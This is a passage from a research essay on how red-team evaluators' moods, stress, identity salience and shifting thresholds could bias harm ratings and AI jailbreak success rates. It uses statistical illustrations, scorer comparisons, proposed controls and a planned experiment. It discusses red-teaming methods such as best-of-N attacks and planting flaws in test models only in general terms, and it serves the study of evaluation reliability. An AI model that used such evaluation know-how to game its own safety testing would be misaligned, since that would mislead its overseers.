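Experimenters have changed harm ratings by drawing raters' attention to the writer's identity. In *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, Sap and colleagues (2019) told some raters that a tweet was probably in African American English and prompted others to think about the author's likely race. Both prompts made raters less likely to call tweets in that dialect offensive.

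This is good evidence that a short prompt can change harm ratings, but the prompt may not have worked by changing the rater's psychological state. It contained useful information, since a word that is insulting in one dialect can be friendly in another. Some raters may also have worried about seeming racist. That worry would make them more lenient here, but it might make them harsher on a chatbot's racist reply.

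Small changes in the layout of a task can change ratings too. *Annotation Sensitivity* (2023) reports an experiment that collected labels for the same tweets in five ways. Some people chose between hate speech, offensive language and neither on a single screen. Others answered separate questions about hate speech and offensive language on two screens, with either question first. Splitting the questions changed how people labelled hate speech. *Order Effects in Annotation Tasks* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2024) found that labels also depended on the order in which people saw the tweets.

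The previous item can raise or lower a rating. Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn found in *Sequence Effects in Crowdsourced Annotations* that, across three crowdsourced data sets, a low-quality item sometimes raised the next item's score and sometimes lowered it. After a death threat, a rater might see a mildly rude reply as harmless, or might still be upset and rate it as more harmful.

Most of these effects should average out if each rater sees the items in a different random order, but they become a systematic bias if all raters see the same order. A rater who becomes more lenient by the fortieth item may be tired, or may have learned what the worst items look like.

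### When harmful output becomes rare

Raters may also change their threshold depending on how often they see harmful output. In *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*, Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018) showed people 1,000 dots ranging from purple to blue and asked whether each one was blue. For some participants, the share of dots from the blue half fell from 50% to 6%, and they began to call dots blue that they would have rejected earlier. When the researchers made blue dots more common instead, people became stricter about which dots they called blue.

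A later experiment is closer to harm rating. In it, 84 Harvard students acted as an ethics board and approved or rejected 240 proposals for research on people. At first, a third of the proposals were unethical according to earlier ratings by several hundred other people. For half the students, that share then fell to about 4%, and they became more likely to reject ambiguous proposals, such as one to give people a plant that supposedly cured itching but actually caused it. The other students, who kept seeing the same share, did not become stricter.

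Levari and colleagues found that people counted more shades as blue when blue dots became rarer, even if the researchers had warned them about the decrease or paid them to be consistent. They tested the warnings and payments only on dots. If harm raters behave in the same way, they will count milder replies as harmful when a model gets safer, and the red-team report will understate the improvement. A whole panel could share this shift, though it isn't an effect of mood.

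Mackworth's observers, and others watching for rare targets, tended to make the opposite mistake and miss more of them. Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021), in *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions*, found a likely reason for the difference. They analysed the answers of 51 people who judged dots both with and without feedback after each answer on whether they were right. When blue dots became rare, people called fewer dots blue if they were getting feedback and more if they were not. In both cases d′ hardly changed and the criterion moved. In an earlier pilot, the effect size was 1.2 with feedback and 0.6 without it.

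Lyu and colleagues suggest that people without feedback notice they are saying yes less often and compensate, while people with feedback notice that more of their mistakes are now false alarms and become more cautious. Harm raters probably don't often learn whether a rating was right, so their category of harm is more likely to widen. But a crowdworker does get some feedback when a client rejects her work. In a second experiment, which used shapes instead of dots, people who had started with feedback did not widen the category even after the feedback stopped.

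Follow-up studies suggest that the effect depends on the material. In *Prevalence-Induced Concept Change*, Albrecht and Spektor describe research in which people widened their idea of an overweight body when judging women but not when judging men. They also report that the effect shrank or disappeared when Levari made the rare category more extreme as well as rarer. People may judge each item partly by comparing it with the most extreme ones they have seen. If so, including a few very harmful replies in every batch might keep raters' thresholds steadier.

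Judging colours and shapes is very different from judging whether a chatbot's reply could hurt someone, and the ethics experiment tested students at only one university. FORRT, a network that promotes open and reproducible research, lists a call for collaborators to repeat the 2018 work with new data. For now, category widening is a plausible risk for harm ratings, and it has better experimental support than most proposed effects of mood.

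### What raters say about their moods

Hettiachchi and colleagues also interviewed nine crowdworkers while they labelled tweets. One man said his mood could change his answers. On some days he might think, "I hate how sensitive the whole world is today", and so choose "not hate speech". A woman said labelling hate speech was so tiring that she had to leave her computer about every half hour.

By the man's account, irritation would make him more lenient, though it could just as easily make a rater score everything more harshly. He also described himself as a strong believer in free speech, so a bad mood might exaggerate a view he already held. If so, the same bad mood could push two raters in opposite directions, which would add more noise than bias unless the panel shared similar views.

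But this is one person's guess about himself. People often misjudge what influences them, and nobody compared his labels on good and bad days. The interviews also suggest why moods might matter less in paid work. Several workers said they followed the instructions even when they disagreed, because a client could refuse to pay for answers that looked subjective. A clear definition of hate speech would also leave less room for feelings to affect the labels.

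*Improving Annotator Selection in Active Learning* (Mortágua, 2025), a master's dissertation at the University of Coimbra, proposes choosing who labels an item partly by their current mood and fatigue. This reduced labelling errors, but the annotators were simulated, and the simulation assumed that mood and fatigue affected performance. Fatigue worsened performance by 2% in one version and 4% in another. The result shows that scheduling could help if those assumptions are right, but it doesn't test them. The simulated tasks also had correct answers, such as identifying handwritten digits, so the result is little evidence about thresholds for harm.

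Researchers already take precautions against identity salience. Hettiachchi and colleagues asked their demographic questions last because earlier work had suggested that asking them first could make people more self-aware and influence their answers. Pei and Jurgens also asked most of theirs afterwards. This was sensible, but it means neither study can show whether asking first would have changed the ratings. They could have tested this by putting the questions first for a random half of the raters, as Stricker and Ward did with students taking real tests.

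None of the rating studies described here randomly assigned people to a mood or reminded them of their own identity before they judged harmful text. The closest evidence on induced feelings comes from research on disgust and moral judgement, in which a bitter drink did not reliably make people judge more harshly.

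## How far a state effect could move a reported result

Nobody has measured how much an evaluator's psychological state changes red-team findings. But we can take an effect size from psychology, assume it carries over, and calculate how it would change a success rate, a search for flaws or a team's average. The results are illustrations, not estimates, but they show which findings a small effect could change noticeably and which it would hardly change.

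### Ratings near a cut-off

Suppose that raters' judgements of severity follow a bell curve across a model's outputs, and that 10% of outputs are above the cut-off for harm. The top 10% of a bell curve starts 1.28 standard deviations above the mean. If raters become harsher and every judgement rises by *s* standard deviations, then

success rate = 1 − Φ(1.28 − s)

where Φ is the share of a bell curve below a given point. The table uses effect sizes from the experiments on women's mathematics scores.

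| Shift (*s*) | Where the size comes from | Reported success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No effect | 10% |
| 0.006 | Estimate in the *Registered Replication Report* | 10.1% |
| 0.15 | Edge of that estimate's confidence interval | 12.9% |
| 0.2 | A small effect by convention | 14% |
| 0.82 | The original 2005 experiment | 32% |

Effects on test scores apply to harm ratings only by analogy, and nobody knows which way stereotype threat would push a rating. A downward shift of 0.2 would cut the reported rate to 7%, so two panels shifted in opposite directions could report 7% and 14% for the same outputs.

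Research on feelings and judgement is a little closer to harm rating, but its effect sizes vary widely. The average effect of unrelated disgust on moral judgement is 0.11, which would raise the success rate to 12%. After correction for publication bias, the average effect would leave the rate at about 10%. The average effect for the link between fear and perceived risk is larger, a *d* of about 0.45, and would raise the rate to 20%, but that average includes people with lasting anxiety.

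Borrowing an effect size this way could also overstate the change. Psychologists usually divide an effect by how much people's scores differ, but here it should be divided by how much outputs differ in severity. Suppose the standard deviation is half a point for raters' average scores and one point for the outputs' severity. An effect of 0.2 then raises each rating by a tenth of a point, and the success rate rises from 10% to 12% rather than 14%.

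The starting rate affects how serious the error looks. A shift of 0.2 would raise a success rate of 50% to 58%, and one of 1% to 1.7%. The second change is smaller in percentage points but much larger in proportion. At that lower rate, a company whose raters were unusually harsh in the spring and back to normal in the autumn could report cutting harmful output by 40% without having changed the model.

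A significance test would not reveal the mistake. If a company tested the same model twice, with 1,000 outputs each time, and got 10% from calm raters and 14% from harsh ones, the difference would have a p-value of about 0.006. The test would correctly show that chance was an unlikely explanation, but not that the raters caused the difference.

Comparisons between two models are more reliable when the same people rate both in the same period. If the true rates were 5% and 10%, a shared shift of 0.2 would turn them into about 7% and 14%. Both rates would be too high, but the second would still be about twice the first.

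Chouldechova and colleagues reach the same problem from the theory of measurement. They argue that two attack success rates are comparable only if both estimate quantities that it makes sense to compare, and if both measure those quantities accurately. For the second condition, let *a* be the true success rate, with H and F again the shares of harmful and harmless outputs that a scorer flags. On average,

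reported rate = H × a + F × (1 − a)

In their example, half of each model's outputs are harmful, and a scorer classifies 80% of each model's outputs correctly. Yet it reports a harmful rate of 46% for one model and 60% for the other. This happens if it flags 76% of the harmful outputs and 16% of the harmless ones from the first model, but 90% and 30% from the second. A scorer can therefore be equally accurate on two models and still bias the comparison between them.

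Chouldechova and colleagues consider scorers that make different mistakes on different models. A criterion shift between two exercises would cause the same problem, because it changes both H and F. When harmful output is rare, F matters most. At a true rate of 2%, raising F from 5% to 7% adds about two percentage points to the reported rate, an increase roughly equal to the true rate.

### Finding a flaw at least once

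A red team can also report a list of flaws, and then the important question is whether anyone triggered a flaw at all. If each attempt has the same chance *p* of triggering it, and the attempts are independent, the chance of finding it at least once in *n* attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

The figures here are illustrative and assume that stress lowers *p* by a fifth. A calm team with a 2% chance per attempt would find the flaw within 100 attempts 87% of the time, and a stressed team with a 1.6% chance would find it 80% of the time. Over 500 attempts, both teams would almost certainly find it. If the flaw were rarer, with a 0.1% chance per attempt for the calm team, a difference would remain after 500 attempts, with the calm team finding it 39% of the time and the stressed team 33%.

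If each of *n* attempts has a small chance *p* of triggering a flaw, the team's chance of finding it is roughly 1 − e^(−np), which depends only on *np*, the number of times the team would expect to trigger the flaw. Stopping after 80 attempts instead of 100 therefore lowers the chance of discovery about as much as making every attempt a fifth less likely to work. A drop of a fifth in *np* lowers the chance of finding a particular flaw by at most about 8 percentage points, and the loss is greatest when a calm team would expect to trigger the flaw about once.

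Small losses can add up across many flaws. If a model had 100 flaws of the rarer kind, the calm team would find about 39 and the stressed team about 33. The stressed team's report would list about six fewer flaws, and readers could not tell which ones were missing.

Rare flaws of this sort exist. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, put 313 harmful requests to five small models. One model, Llama-3.1-8B, gave a harmful reply to 1.6% of the requests when it answered each once. When it answered each 10,000 times, 74% of the requests produced at least one harmful reply. Angell and colleagues point out that a harmful reply with a one-in-a-million chance would occur about once a day in a product that handles a million queries daily. For a flaw that rare, the number of attempts matters far more than the team's state, since a team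 making 10,000 attempts would have a 1% chance of seeing it if calm and 0.8% if stressed.

The formula overestimates successes when some requests are much harder to exploit than others. In *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026) find that the chance per attempt varies between requests, so discoveries come more slowly than the average chance would suggest. Suppose a team tests 100 requests, half of which have a 4% chance of producing harm on each attempt while the other half have none. After 100 attempts at each request, a calm team would expect to succeed with 49 of them, rather than the 87 the formula predicts from the 2% average. A stressed team would expect 48, so stress matters far less here than the variation between requests.

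The attempts may not be independent either. A red teamer who keeps rewording a failed approach learns less from her twentieth attempt than from her second. If stress made people less flexible, as some experiments suggest, it could reduce the number of useful attempts without changing the number they record. There may also be parts of a model that nobody tests, such as the harder areas that Feffer and colleagues suspect hurried crowdworkers of skipping. In those areas *n* is zero, so a calm team would find no more than a stressed one.

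The rule for counting successes can change a reported result more than an evaluator's state can. Chouldechova and colleagues describe a paper that reported a success rate of 89% for a new attack and 31% for an older one. The new attack had 392 tries at each request and succeeded if any response was harmful, while the older one had a single try. If each response has a 1% chance of being harmful, the chance of at least one harmful response in 392 is 98%. The two percentages measured different things, so a larger sample would not have made them comparable.

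An evaluator's state could also affect the search and the scoring in opposite directions. Suppose stress lowers the share of a team's outputs that a calm rater would call harmful from 10% to 8%, but also makes the team's ratings harsher by 0.2 standard deviations. The team would then report a success rate of about 11%, slightly above a calm team's 10%, although it had produced fewer outputs that a calm rater would call harmful.

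### Moods that a whole team shares

Averaging helps with private moods because one person's bad day usually coincides with someone else's good one. How much it helps depends on *r*, the correlation between the states of people on the same team. For a team of *k* people,

variance of the team's mean = individual variance × [r + (1 − r)/k]

With 20 people whose moods are unrelated, the team's mean has a standard deviation 0.22 times that of an individual. If the correlation *r* between their moods is only 0.1, this rises to 0.38, about the same as for seven people with unrelated moods. Recruiting more people soon stops helping, because even with 1,000 the figure would be 0.32. *k* is also smaller than the headcount when a few people do most of the work, as in Anthropic's 2022 exercise.

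An analyst who assumed that the moods were unrelated would also be too confident. With 20 people and an *r* of 0.1, her 95% confidence interval would contain the true value only about 75% of the time.

Arbuzov (2026), in *Decision System Engineering*, applies the same formula to lasting biases that judges share. If twelve judges have trained together and their biases have a correlation of 0.9, averaging their scores reduces those biases about as much as averaging 1.1 independent judges would. The random error in the average still falls to 0.29 of one judge's. The panel's average therefore looks much more precise than a single judge's score but is almost as biased.

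An *r* of 0.1 is plausible. Van Hooft and Van Mierlo (2018), in *When Teams Fail to Self-Regulate*, asked students on 209 debating teams how stressed they were, shortly before a debate that counted towards their grade. Team membership explained 15% of the variation in stress, an *r* of 0.15, and values from 0.05 to 0.20 are typical in research on teams. More stressed teams also debated slightly worse (a correlation of −0.17), though poor preparation could explain both. The students worked in twos and threes and met regularly, so crowdworkers who never speak to one another probably have less similar moods, though people at a live event may be more like the students.

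Suppose that each standard deviation of stress makes a person's ratings 0.2 standard deviations harsher, and that the usual success rate is 10%. If the moods of a team's 20 members are unrelated, a team one standard deviation more stressed than the average team would report about 10.8%. If the members' moods are correlated at *r* = 0.1, it would report 11.4%. Neither error is large, and an unusually calm team, which is just as likely, would report a rate below 10%.

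A shared deadline is a bigger problem than private moods, which mainly add noise. If the deadline makes everyone one standard deviation more stressed, the team reports 14%, whether it has five members or 500. The 15% from the debating teams does not include this kind of effect, because all the teams had the same deadlines and only differences between teams count towards *r*. Combining several exercises would not remove the error if most of them took place in a rush before a release, so such deadlines could produce a systematic bias.

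A shared briefing could have the same effect by changing what raters believe. *When Is a Crowd Wise?* (2014) and *Neutral Pivoting* (2024) are both about group predictions, but their reasoning also applies to ratings. According to *When Is a Crowd Wise?*, averaging works well when people judge independently and without much bias, and can work less well when they see one another's answers. *Neutral Pivoting* adds that errors caused by shared information do not shrink as the group grows. If an organiser opens a session by describing a frightening attack on a similar model, all the raters may start with the same exaggerated sense of danger, whereas a rater who read about the attack on her own would affect only her own scores.

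### Differences that researchers have measured

The effects of choosing a different scorer are well documented, unlike the effects of mood. Wan and colleagues applied eight automated scorers to identical outputs from two of Meta's small Llama models. The reported success rates ranged from 1.9% to 7.7%, with both extremes coming from the same 520 responses. One of the researchers labelled those responses by hand and counted 5.0% as successes. Going from 1.9% to 7.7% on the bell curve takes a shift of 0.65 standard deviations, more than three times the illustrative small effect.

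The choice of scorer could reverse the ranking of the models. One scorer gave success rates of 4.4% for Llama-2 and 1.9% for Llama-3, while another gave 3.5% and 7.7%. The hand labels showed little difference between the two models. The cut-off also affected the results: with one scorer that rated harm from 1 to 5, counting a 3 or higher as a success gave a rate of 4.6%, while counting only a 5 gave 1.3%.

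The full range exaggerates how much scorers usually disagree. All eight scorers agreed on 928 of the 1,040 responses, and six of them put the two models within a percentage point of each other. Some of the gap was error, since the scorer that reported 7.7% often flagged refusals to help make weapons. One person made all the hand labels, so that person's threshold, and perhaps their state on the day, affected every label.

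Other automated scorers differ even more. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (2026) compares automated scores with human majority votes on 596 outputs. Three general-purpose chat models used as judges flagged between 6% and 65% of the outputs that people had called harmful. If a company switched from the most sensitive of these judges to the least sensitive, its reported success rate would fall by roughly nine tenths.

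The choice of test requests can matter just as much. Chouldechova and colleagues looked at ten supposedly harmful requests about political activities. The requests came from a study that had reported success rates above 80% in that category on two OpenAI models. Chouldechova and colleagues judged that answering one would clearly break OpenAI's policy, seven were borderline and two were acceptable. If a model helps with an acceptable request, even a calm and consistent scorer following the study's rules will record a successful attack.

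The effects of instructions look smaller. In the simulation by Feffer and colleagues, 20,812 of the 22,500 attacks produced usable results. Attacks succeeded 21.7% of the time when the instructions included examples and 14.4% when they did not. The rate was 15.1% with definitions of harm and 18.7% without. It was 18.0% for short instructions, 14.9% for medium ones and 19.2% for long ones.

Converting these differences into shifts on a bell curve puts them on the same scale:

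| What changed | Success rates | Equivalent shift |
|---|---|---|
| Automated scorer (Wan and colleagues) | 1.9% and 7.7% | 0.65 |
| Cut-off on a five-point scale (Wan and colleagues) | 1.3% and 4.6% | 0.54 |
| Examples in the instructions (Feffer and colleagues) | 14.4% and 21.7% | 0.28 |
| Small state effect (illustration only) | 10% and 14% | 0.20 |
| Medium or long instructions (Feffer and colleagues) | 14.9% and 19.2% | 0.17 |
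| Definitions of harm (Feffer and colleagues) | 18.7% and 15.1% | 0.14 |

A small state effect that everyone shared would therefore be about as large as the measured effects of instructions, and well below the largest differences between scorers. This weakens the view that instructions matter far more than moods, because the effects in the simulation aren't large enough to make a shared mood negligible. But the state effect in the table is hypothetical. If the true shift is nearer the 0.006 in the *Registered Replication Report*, the values in all the other rows are more than 20 times as large.

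Differences between models can be small enough for a panel-wide shift in harshness to matter. In Feffer and colleagues' analysis, a target model one standard deviation more vulnerable than average had about 1.3 times the odds of producing harmful output. At the success rates they observed, a scorer 0.2 standard deviations harsher would multiply the odds by about 1.4. If a panel became that much harsher between two exercises, the safer of two such models could look more dangerous.

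The results on the wording of instructions come from AI attackers, and the size of the effect on people is unknown. Feffer and colleagues found the same main patterns when they used a more capable model as the attacker, so the patterns are not specific to one model. But people may skim long instructions, ask the organiser about an ambiguous sentence, or ignore an example that seems irrelevant. Any of these could make the effect of the wording larger or smaller than in the simulation.

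## Controls for evaluation protocols and the experiment that is missing

An organiser can protect a red-team finding from evaluators' psychological states without knowing whether those states matter. Most of the controls also catch ordinary errors, such as a red teamer marking her own work generously, so they are worth having even if psychological states have no effect. Others improve accuracy less than they seem to, and adjusting scores for mood could make a finding less accurate.

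### Who rates, and what they know

The most valuable control is to have one group of people probe the model and another rate its output, because a red teamer who has worked on an attack for an hour wants it to count as a success. Separating the roles also stops one person's state from affecting both the search and the scores and producing two errors that could cancel out.

NIST (2025), the US standards agency, separated the two jobs in a pilot of ARIA, its programme for testing AI applications. Red teamers tried to break the applications' guardrails, and annotators then labelled the conversations. NIST also asked the red teamers how many of their attacks had worked, and it turned each group's answers into risk scores out of 10. For three example applications, the scores were 3.5 to 3.8 based on the annotators' labels and 2.2 to 3.3 based on the red teamers' answers. The choice of whose judgement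 to report can therefore change the result, but the gap doesn't show that the red teamers were too lenient, because the two groups answered different questions.

Separation means the organiser has to pay a second group and expose more people to unpleasant material. Raters may also miss something the red teamer understood, such as why an innocent-looking recipe is dangerous. The organiser can deal with this by showing raters the red teamer's explanation after they have given a first score, and recording whether they change it.

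Raters should not know which model produced a reply, who attacked it or when. Otherwise, someone who expects the newest model to be safer may judge its replies more leniently. Software can easily remove names and dates, though a reply may still reveal the model by naming it or by its style. To check that the blinding worked, the organiser can ask raters at the end to guess which model they were reading and see whether they do better than chance.

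Blinding can hide useful information, such as the dialect a writer uses. The organiser should give every rater what they need to understand the text and withhold the rest. Blinding is worthwhile whether or not raters' psychological states bias their findings, but it has no effect on the mood raters bring with them.

### Random order and repeated items

If a company tests one model in March and another in September, any difference between the panels' moods can be mistaken for a difference between the models. The company can address this by testing both models in the same period and assigning them to red teamers at random, so that a shared mood affects both. Giving each rater the transcripts in a different random order mostly averages out the effect of one transcript on how the next is rated.

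This requires keeping the old model available, which is sometimes expensive. A cheaper option is to mix some March transcripts into the September queue and have the September panel rate both. That makes the ratings comparable, but it can't correct for how hard the March team searched. Random assignment is a standard precaution in experiments and would be worth having even if every evaluator were calm.

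It protects comparisons better than absolute rates, which a harsh panel would still inflate. The organiser can detect that inflation by including anchor items, which are transcripts that raters see again at intervals. Items near the cut-off are the most useful, because raters in any mood will flag an explicit death threat.

Suppose 20 raters each score the same 20 borderline anchors in two different weeks, and the share they flag rises from 50% to 58%. If the ratings are independent, chance alone would typically move that share by 3 or 4 percentage points, so a rise of 8 is worth investigating. For a single rater scoring 20 anchors, the typical chance movement is about 16 points. Anchors are therefore much better for detecting a change in a panel than in one rater.

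Anchors might take up a tenth of the rating time. Raters may also remember the striking ones, so the organiser needs several sets of similar difficulty. Anchors don't show why ratings have drifted, which could be because of tiredness, practice or the growing rarity of harmful output. They are therefore useful even if moods have no effect, since people in Levari and colleagues' experiments changed their thresholds without any change in mood. When anchor ratings drift, it is safer to have a different panel re-rate the affected transcripts than to subtract the drift from everyone's scores.

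### Sessions and written criteria

People monitoring for rare targets start to miss them within about half an hour, so rating in half-hour blocks with breaks is a reasonable starting point. This evidence comes from studies of people watching dials and similar displays, and the right block length for reading transcripts may differ.

Red teamers need different treatment because a tight time limit could cause the time pressure that seems to harm creativity most. Most participants in the South Korean study thought 45 minutes was too short. Letting red teamers save an attack and return to it the next day would be better.

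Spreading the work over several days reduces the effect of a single bad day. If daily swings in a panel's shared mood move its ratings by 0.2 standard deviations, averaging over five unrelated days reduces the typical error to 0.09. Averaging helps less when all five days fall before the same deadline, because the deadline will affect all of them. An organiser can also cap how much of the data any one person supplies, although that would mean paying the most skilled red teamers to do less.

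If evaluators' psychological states have no effect on their findings, session limits improve accuracy the least of any control here. The remaining reasons to use them are evaluators' welfare and productivity. Majumdar and colleagues note that contact with harmful content can both hurt red teamers and lower their productivity.

Written criteria help with a much larger problem, which is that raters choose their own thresholds. In NIST's pilot, annotators reported a guardrail failure in 185 of the 630 cases where they gave a definite answer, or 29%. Among the labels NIST describes as calibrated, the figure was 49 of 267, or 18%. The two sets may not cover the same conversations, so calibration may not explain the whole difference. For comparison, a shared shift of 0.2 standard deviations would lower a rate of 29% to about 23%.

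The main drawback is that a definition can exclude harms its writer didn't think of. NIST's questionnaire includes a simple remedy, a question about whether red teamers saw anything harmful outside the scenario. It may also be wise to give raters the full definition and red teamers a looser one. In the 2026 simulation by Feffer and colleagues, instructions with definitions produced fewer successful attacks. They suggest that an example gives an attacker a pattern to imitate, while a definition sets a boundary and may trigger a refusal. Their attackers were AI models. A person probably wouldn't refuse for that reason, but might stop looking beyond the definition.

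The criteria should also fix the number of attempts. Japan AISI, the Japanese government's AI safety institute, notes in its 2025 red-teaming guide that a model may answer the same prompt differently each time, so an attack that fails once may work later. It advises testers to decide in advance what counts as success and how often to repeat an attack, and to keep logs. A fixed number also prevents a discouraged red teamer from giving up after one refusal while a determined one tries fifty times. Such criteria are worth writing whether or not evaluators' psychological states turn out to bias their findings.

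### Analysing and reporting the results

A mixed-effects model can give each evaluator and each session a separate term:

log-odds of "harmful" = β₀ + β(model) + u(evaluator) + v(session) + w(transcript)

Here β(model) is the difference between models that the organiser wants to measure. The terms *u*, *v* and *w* are random effects. The analysis assumes that each kind follows a bell curve centred on zero, and estimates the curve's width. A wide curve for sessions would mean that ratings vary from one session to the next, which moods could cause.

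Accounting for differences between evaluators can make a result much less certain. Suppose 40 raters each score 50 transcripts from one model, and differences between raters account for a tenth of the variance in scores. The 2,000 ratings then estimate the model's average score about as precisely as 340 independent ratings would. An analysis that ignored this would report a confidence interval less than half as wide as it should be.

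Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) propose mixed-effects models for AI benchmarks, partly because these models can estimate how much each source contributes to the variation in scores. Their work, published by NIST, illustrates the method with 22 language models on three automated benchmarks. Applying it to human raters would require additional terms for evaluator and session.

The method requires little beyond a statistician's time, provided the organiser records who rated what and when. Each evaluator must also work in several sessions, or the analysis cannot separate an evaluator's usual harshness from the effect of a particular session. The analysis also cannot detect a state that every session shares, because the effect of that state becomes part of β₀. The model needs the evaluator term anyway, since raters differ for many reasons besides mood. Finding that sessions do not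 differ would also be useful to the organiser.

The last control is to report who the evaluators were and what they were told. This lets readers judge which errors are likely, though it doesn't prevent any. In the simulation, changing the kind of harm named in the instructions typically changed the odds of a successful attack by a factor of 1.24, nearly as much as changing the target model did. Feffer and colleagues conclude that nobody can interpret a success rate without knowing the instructions. They recommend describing the main features of the instructions when publishing the exact wording would help attackers.

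The list of questions that Feffer and colleagues published in 2024 is a good basis for describing the team. It covers why the organiser included or excluded people, how many came from outside the company, how varied their backgrounds were and what they stood to gain. An organiser could add the dates, the length of sessions, any approaching deadline and the number of transcripts that raters skipped. Privacy limits how much detail is possible. If a panel includes three chemists, for example, a table of their ages and genders would identify them.

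### When to ask about identity and mood

To describe a team, an organiser has to ask people about their backgrounds, and the questions may make them think about an identity. It is easiest to ask after the last session. If the organiser needs the answers earlier, such as to recruit a varied panel, she can ask at sign-up, a few days before the work begins. Studies of real tests, including Stricker and Ward's, suggest that asking about background on a form has little effect by itself, so asking at sign-up is a small risk.

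Mood is harder to deal with, because evaluators' answers depend on when the organiser asks about it. A red teamer who reports distress at the end may be upset by what she found. If she reports it at the beginning, the question may have made her notice a feeling she would otherwise have ignored. One solution is to ask a random half of the evaluators beforehand and everyone afterwards. If the two halves produce similar findings, asking beforehand probably had little effect on them. The questions should cover sleep and separate fear from anger, since these two emotions seem to have opposite effects on how dangerous things look.

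Correcting scores for evaluators' measured mood can add more error than it removes. Suppose stress has no effect on ratings, but an organiser estimates its effect from 40 raters. By chance, her estimate will typically be wrong by about 1/√40, or 0.16 standard deviations of rating for each standard deviation of stress. If she then corrects the scores of a panel that is one standard deviation more stressed than usual, she will typically move its average by 0.16 standard deviations in a random direction, which is nearly as large as the small effect she was worried about.

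Even with a perfect measure of stress, the correction reduces the expected squared error only if the true effect is larger than the typical error in the estimate. The effect would have to exceed 0.16 with 40 raters and 0.05 with 400. If the effect differs between raters, as it may, a single correction would also make some ratings worse.

Harmful output can itself distress evaluators, and a larger sample does not solve this problem. Adjusting for distress would therefore remove part of the harm that the evaluation is meant to measure, and it would remove the most from the worst model. Mood data are more useful for deciding which sessions to check. If one afternoon's raters were exhausted, a rested panel can score a sample of the same transcripts.

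### Self-affirmation

Some psychologists have tried to protect people from stereotype threat with self-affirmation, a short exercise in which they write about something they value, such as family or music. Thinking about their wider lives is meant to make a threat to one part of them less troubling. In 2006, Geoffrey Cohen and colleagues reported that such an exercise improved Black pupils' grades.

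Later studies give little reason to use it in red teaming. FORRT's *Reducing the Racial Achievement Gap*, a record of attempts to repeat the 2006 study, lists three replications and classes all three as failed. The most informative, by Hanselman and colleagues in 2017, found no effect and ruled out a benefit larger than 0.10 standard deviations. A 2019 study at a community college found little evidence that a single exercise helped. The third, from 2016, also found no effect. One of its two researchers, Joshua Aronson, had run the original stereotype threat experiments with Steele.

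These studies measured performance in education, which depends on much more than a student's state of mind on one afternoon. An exercise just before a red-teaming session could conceivably have a larger effect. But a fifteen-minute exercise for each of 300 red teamers would take 75 hours of paid work, and they would probably find more flaws by using that time to test the model.

### What current guidance requires

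Official guidance covers some of these controls, but much of it is about automated tests. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), written for a group of nine countries and the European Union, leaves out red teaming and expert assessments. Its advice to judge every model's output with the same criteria, rubrics and graders still applies to human raters. It also recommends checking automated scores against human judgements on a representative sample. If a panel was unusually harsh when it supplied those judgements, a company might adjust its automated scorer to match, and the panel's temporary state would then affect every later result.

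The closest thing to a requirement is the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. According to the European Commission, the code's safety chapter concerns only the few providers of the most advanced models. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, counts red teaming among the evaluations the code calls for. Companies that sign must ensure that their evaluations are valid and reproducible. The text on artificialintelligenceact.eu gives examples of how to show this, including adequate statistical power, control of confounding variables and, where people label the output, either blinding or reports of how well the labellers agree. Because these are only examples, a company could meet the standard without blinding anyone. The list doesn't mention anchor items, session limits or evaluators' states.

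Other parts of the code may help indirectly. For most evaluations, it treats at least 20 business days as appropriate, which leaves room to spread the work out, although that time also has to cover design and analysis. It generally requires qualified evaluators from outside the company. Under the code, companies should also give the staff who assess risk enough independence to be unbiased, and could survey staff anonymously about whether they feel able to raise concerns. These measures would address the pressure from managers that some red teamers have described.

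The international standards bodies ISO and IEC are developing a specification for red teaming AI systems, which is due to include procedures for documenting and reporting findings. Pendse and colleagues point out that OpenAI's account of its external red teaming recommends mental health resources, fair pay and informed consent. These measures protect the red teamers and may also improve their findings, but nobody has tested whether they do.

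### Designing the missing experiment

To find out whether psychological states change red-team findings, researchers would have to assign red teamers to different states at random. The experiment could use most of the controls above, but would also need to induce the states. Feffer and colleagues say their simulation is no substitute for research on people, and they hope it will lead to such research.

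Each participant would first practise on a model that is not part of the experiment, so that the effect of learning the task doesn't hide the other effects. One group would then take the Trier Social Stress Test, another would write about something that made them angry or afraid, and a neutral group would do a dull task of the same length.

Identity salience needs its own comparison, because the theory predicts worse performance only for people targeted by a stereotype. Researchers might recruit women with technical experience, tell half of them that the session measures hacking ability and compares men with women, and tell the other half that they are helping to test software.

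The experiment must check that the induction worked; the warning in the Tularosa study may not have. Kroeper's questionnaire could measure worry about stereotypes, while heart rate and a few short questions could measure stress. Since the questions might remind people of an identity, researchers could put them to a separate group who go through the same induction but not the rest of the experiment.

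Everyone would attack the same frozen models, in which the researchers had planted perhaps 20 flaws, some easy to find and others requiring several steps. The researchers could then count the flaws each team missed, which they can't do with an ordinary model. They would run pilot tests to check whether the flaws were too easy or too hard, since a flaw that everyone or no one finds can't reveal a difference between groups.

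The researchers would register one main outcome for each step of a finding before collecting any data:

- **Choosing:** how many different kinds of attack a participant tries in her first 20 attempts.
- **Persisting:** how many of the planted flaws she triggers in a fixed time, according to raters who don't know which group she was in.
- **Rating:** her threshold (*c*) and her ability to tell harmful from harmless output (d′), on a set of transcripts that everyone scores.
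- **Writing:** whether her report calls the model safe enough to release.

Having all participants rate the same transcripts separates how they rate from what they find when they attack. Half of the participants should rate before they attack, because an induced mood may fade within the hour.

The same experiment could also test whether instructions matter more than states. Researchers could give half of each group instructions with examples and the other half instructions without, then measure both effects in the same people. Detecting whether stress matters more under one set of instructions would take about four times as many participants as detecting a main effect of the same size.

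### How many people it would take

An experiment has 80% power if it has an 80% chance of producing a significant result when the effect is real. With a two-sided test at the 5% level, the number of people needed in each group is approximately

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d²

If the same people work in both states, the total is

n = 2 × (1 − ρ) × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d²

where ρ is the correlation between a person's scores on the two occasions. The more consistent people are, the fewer the experiment needs, because each person serves as her own comparison.

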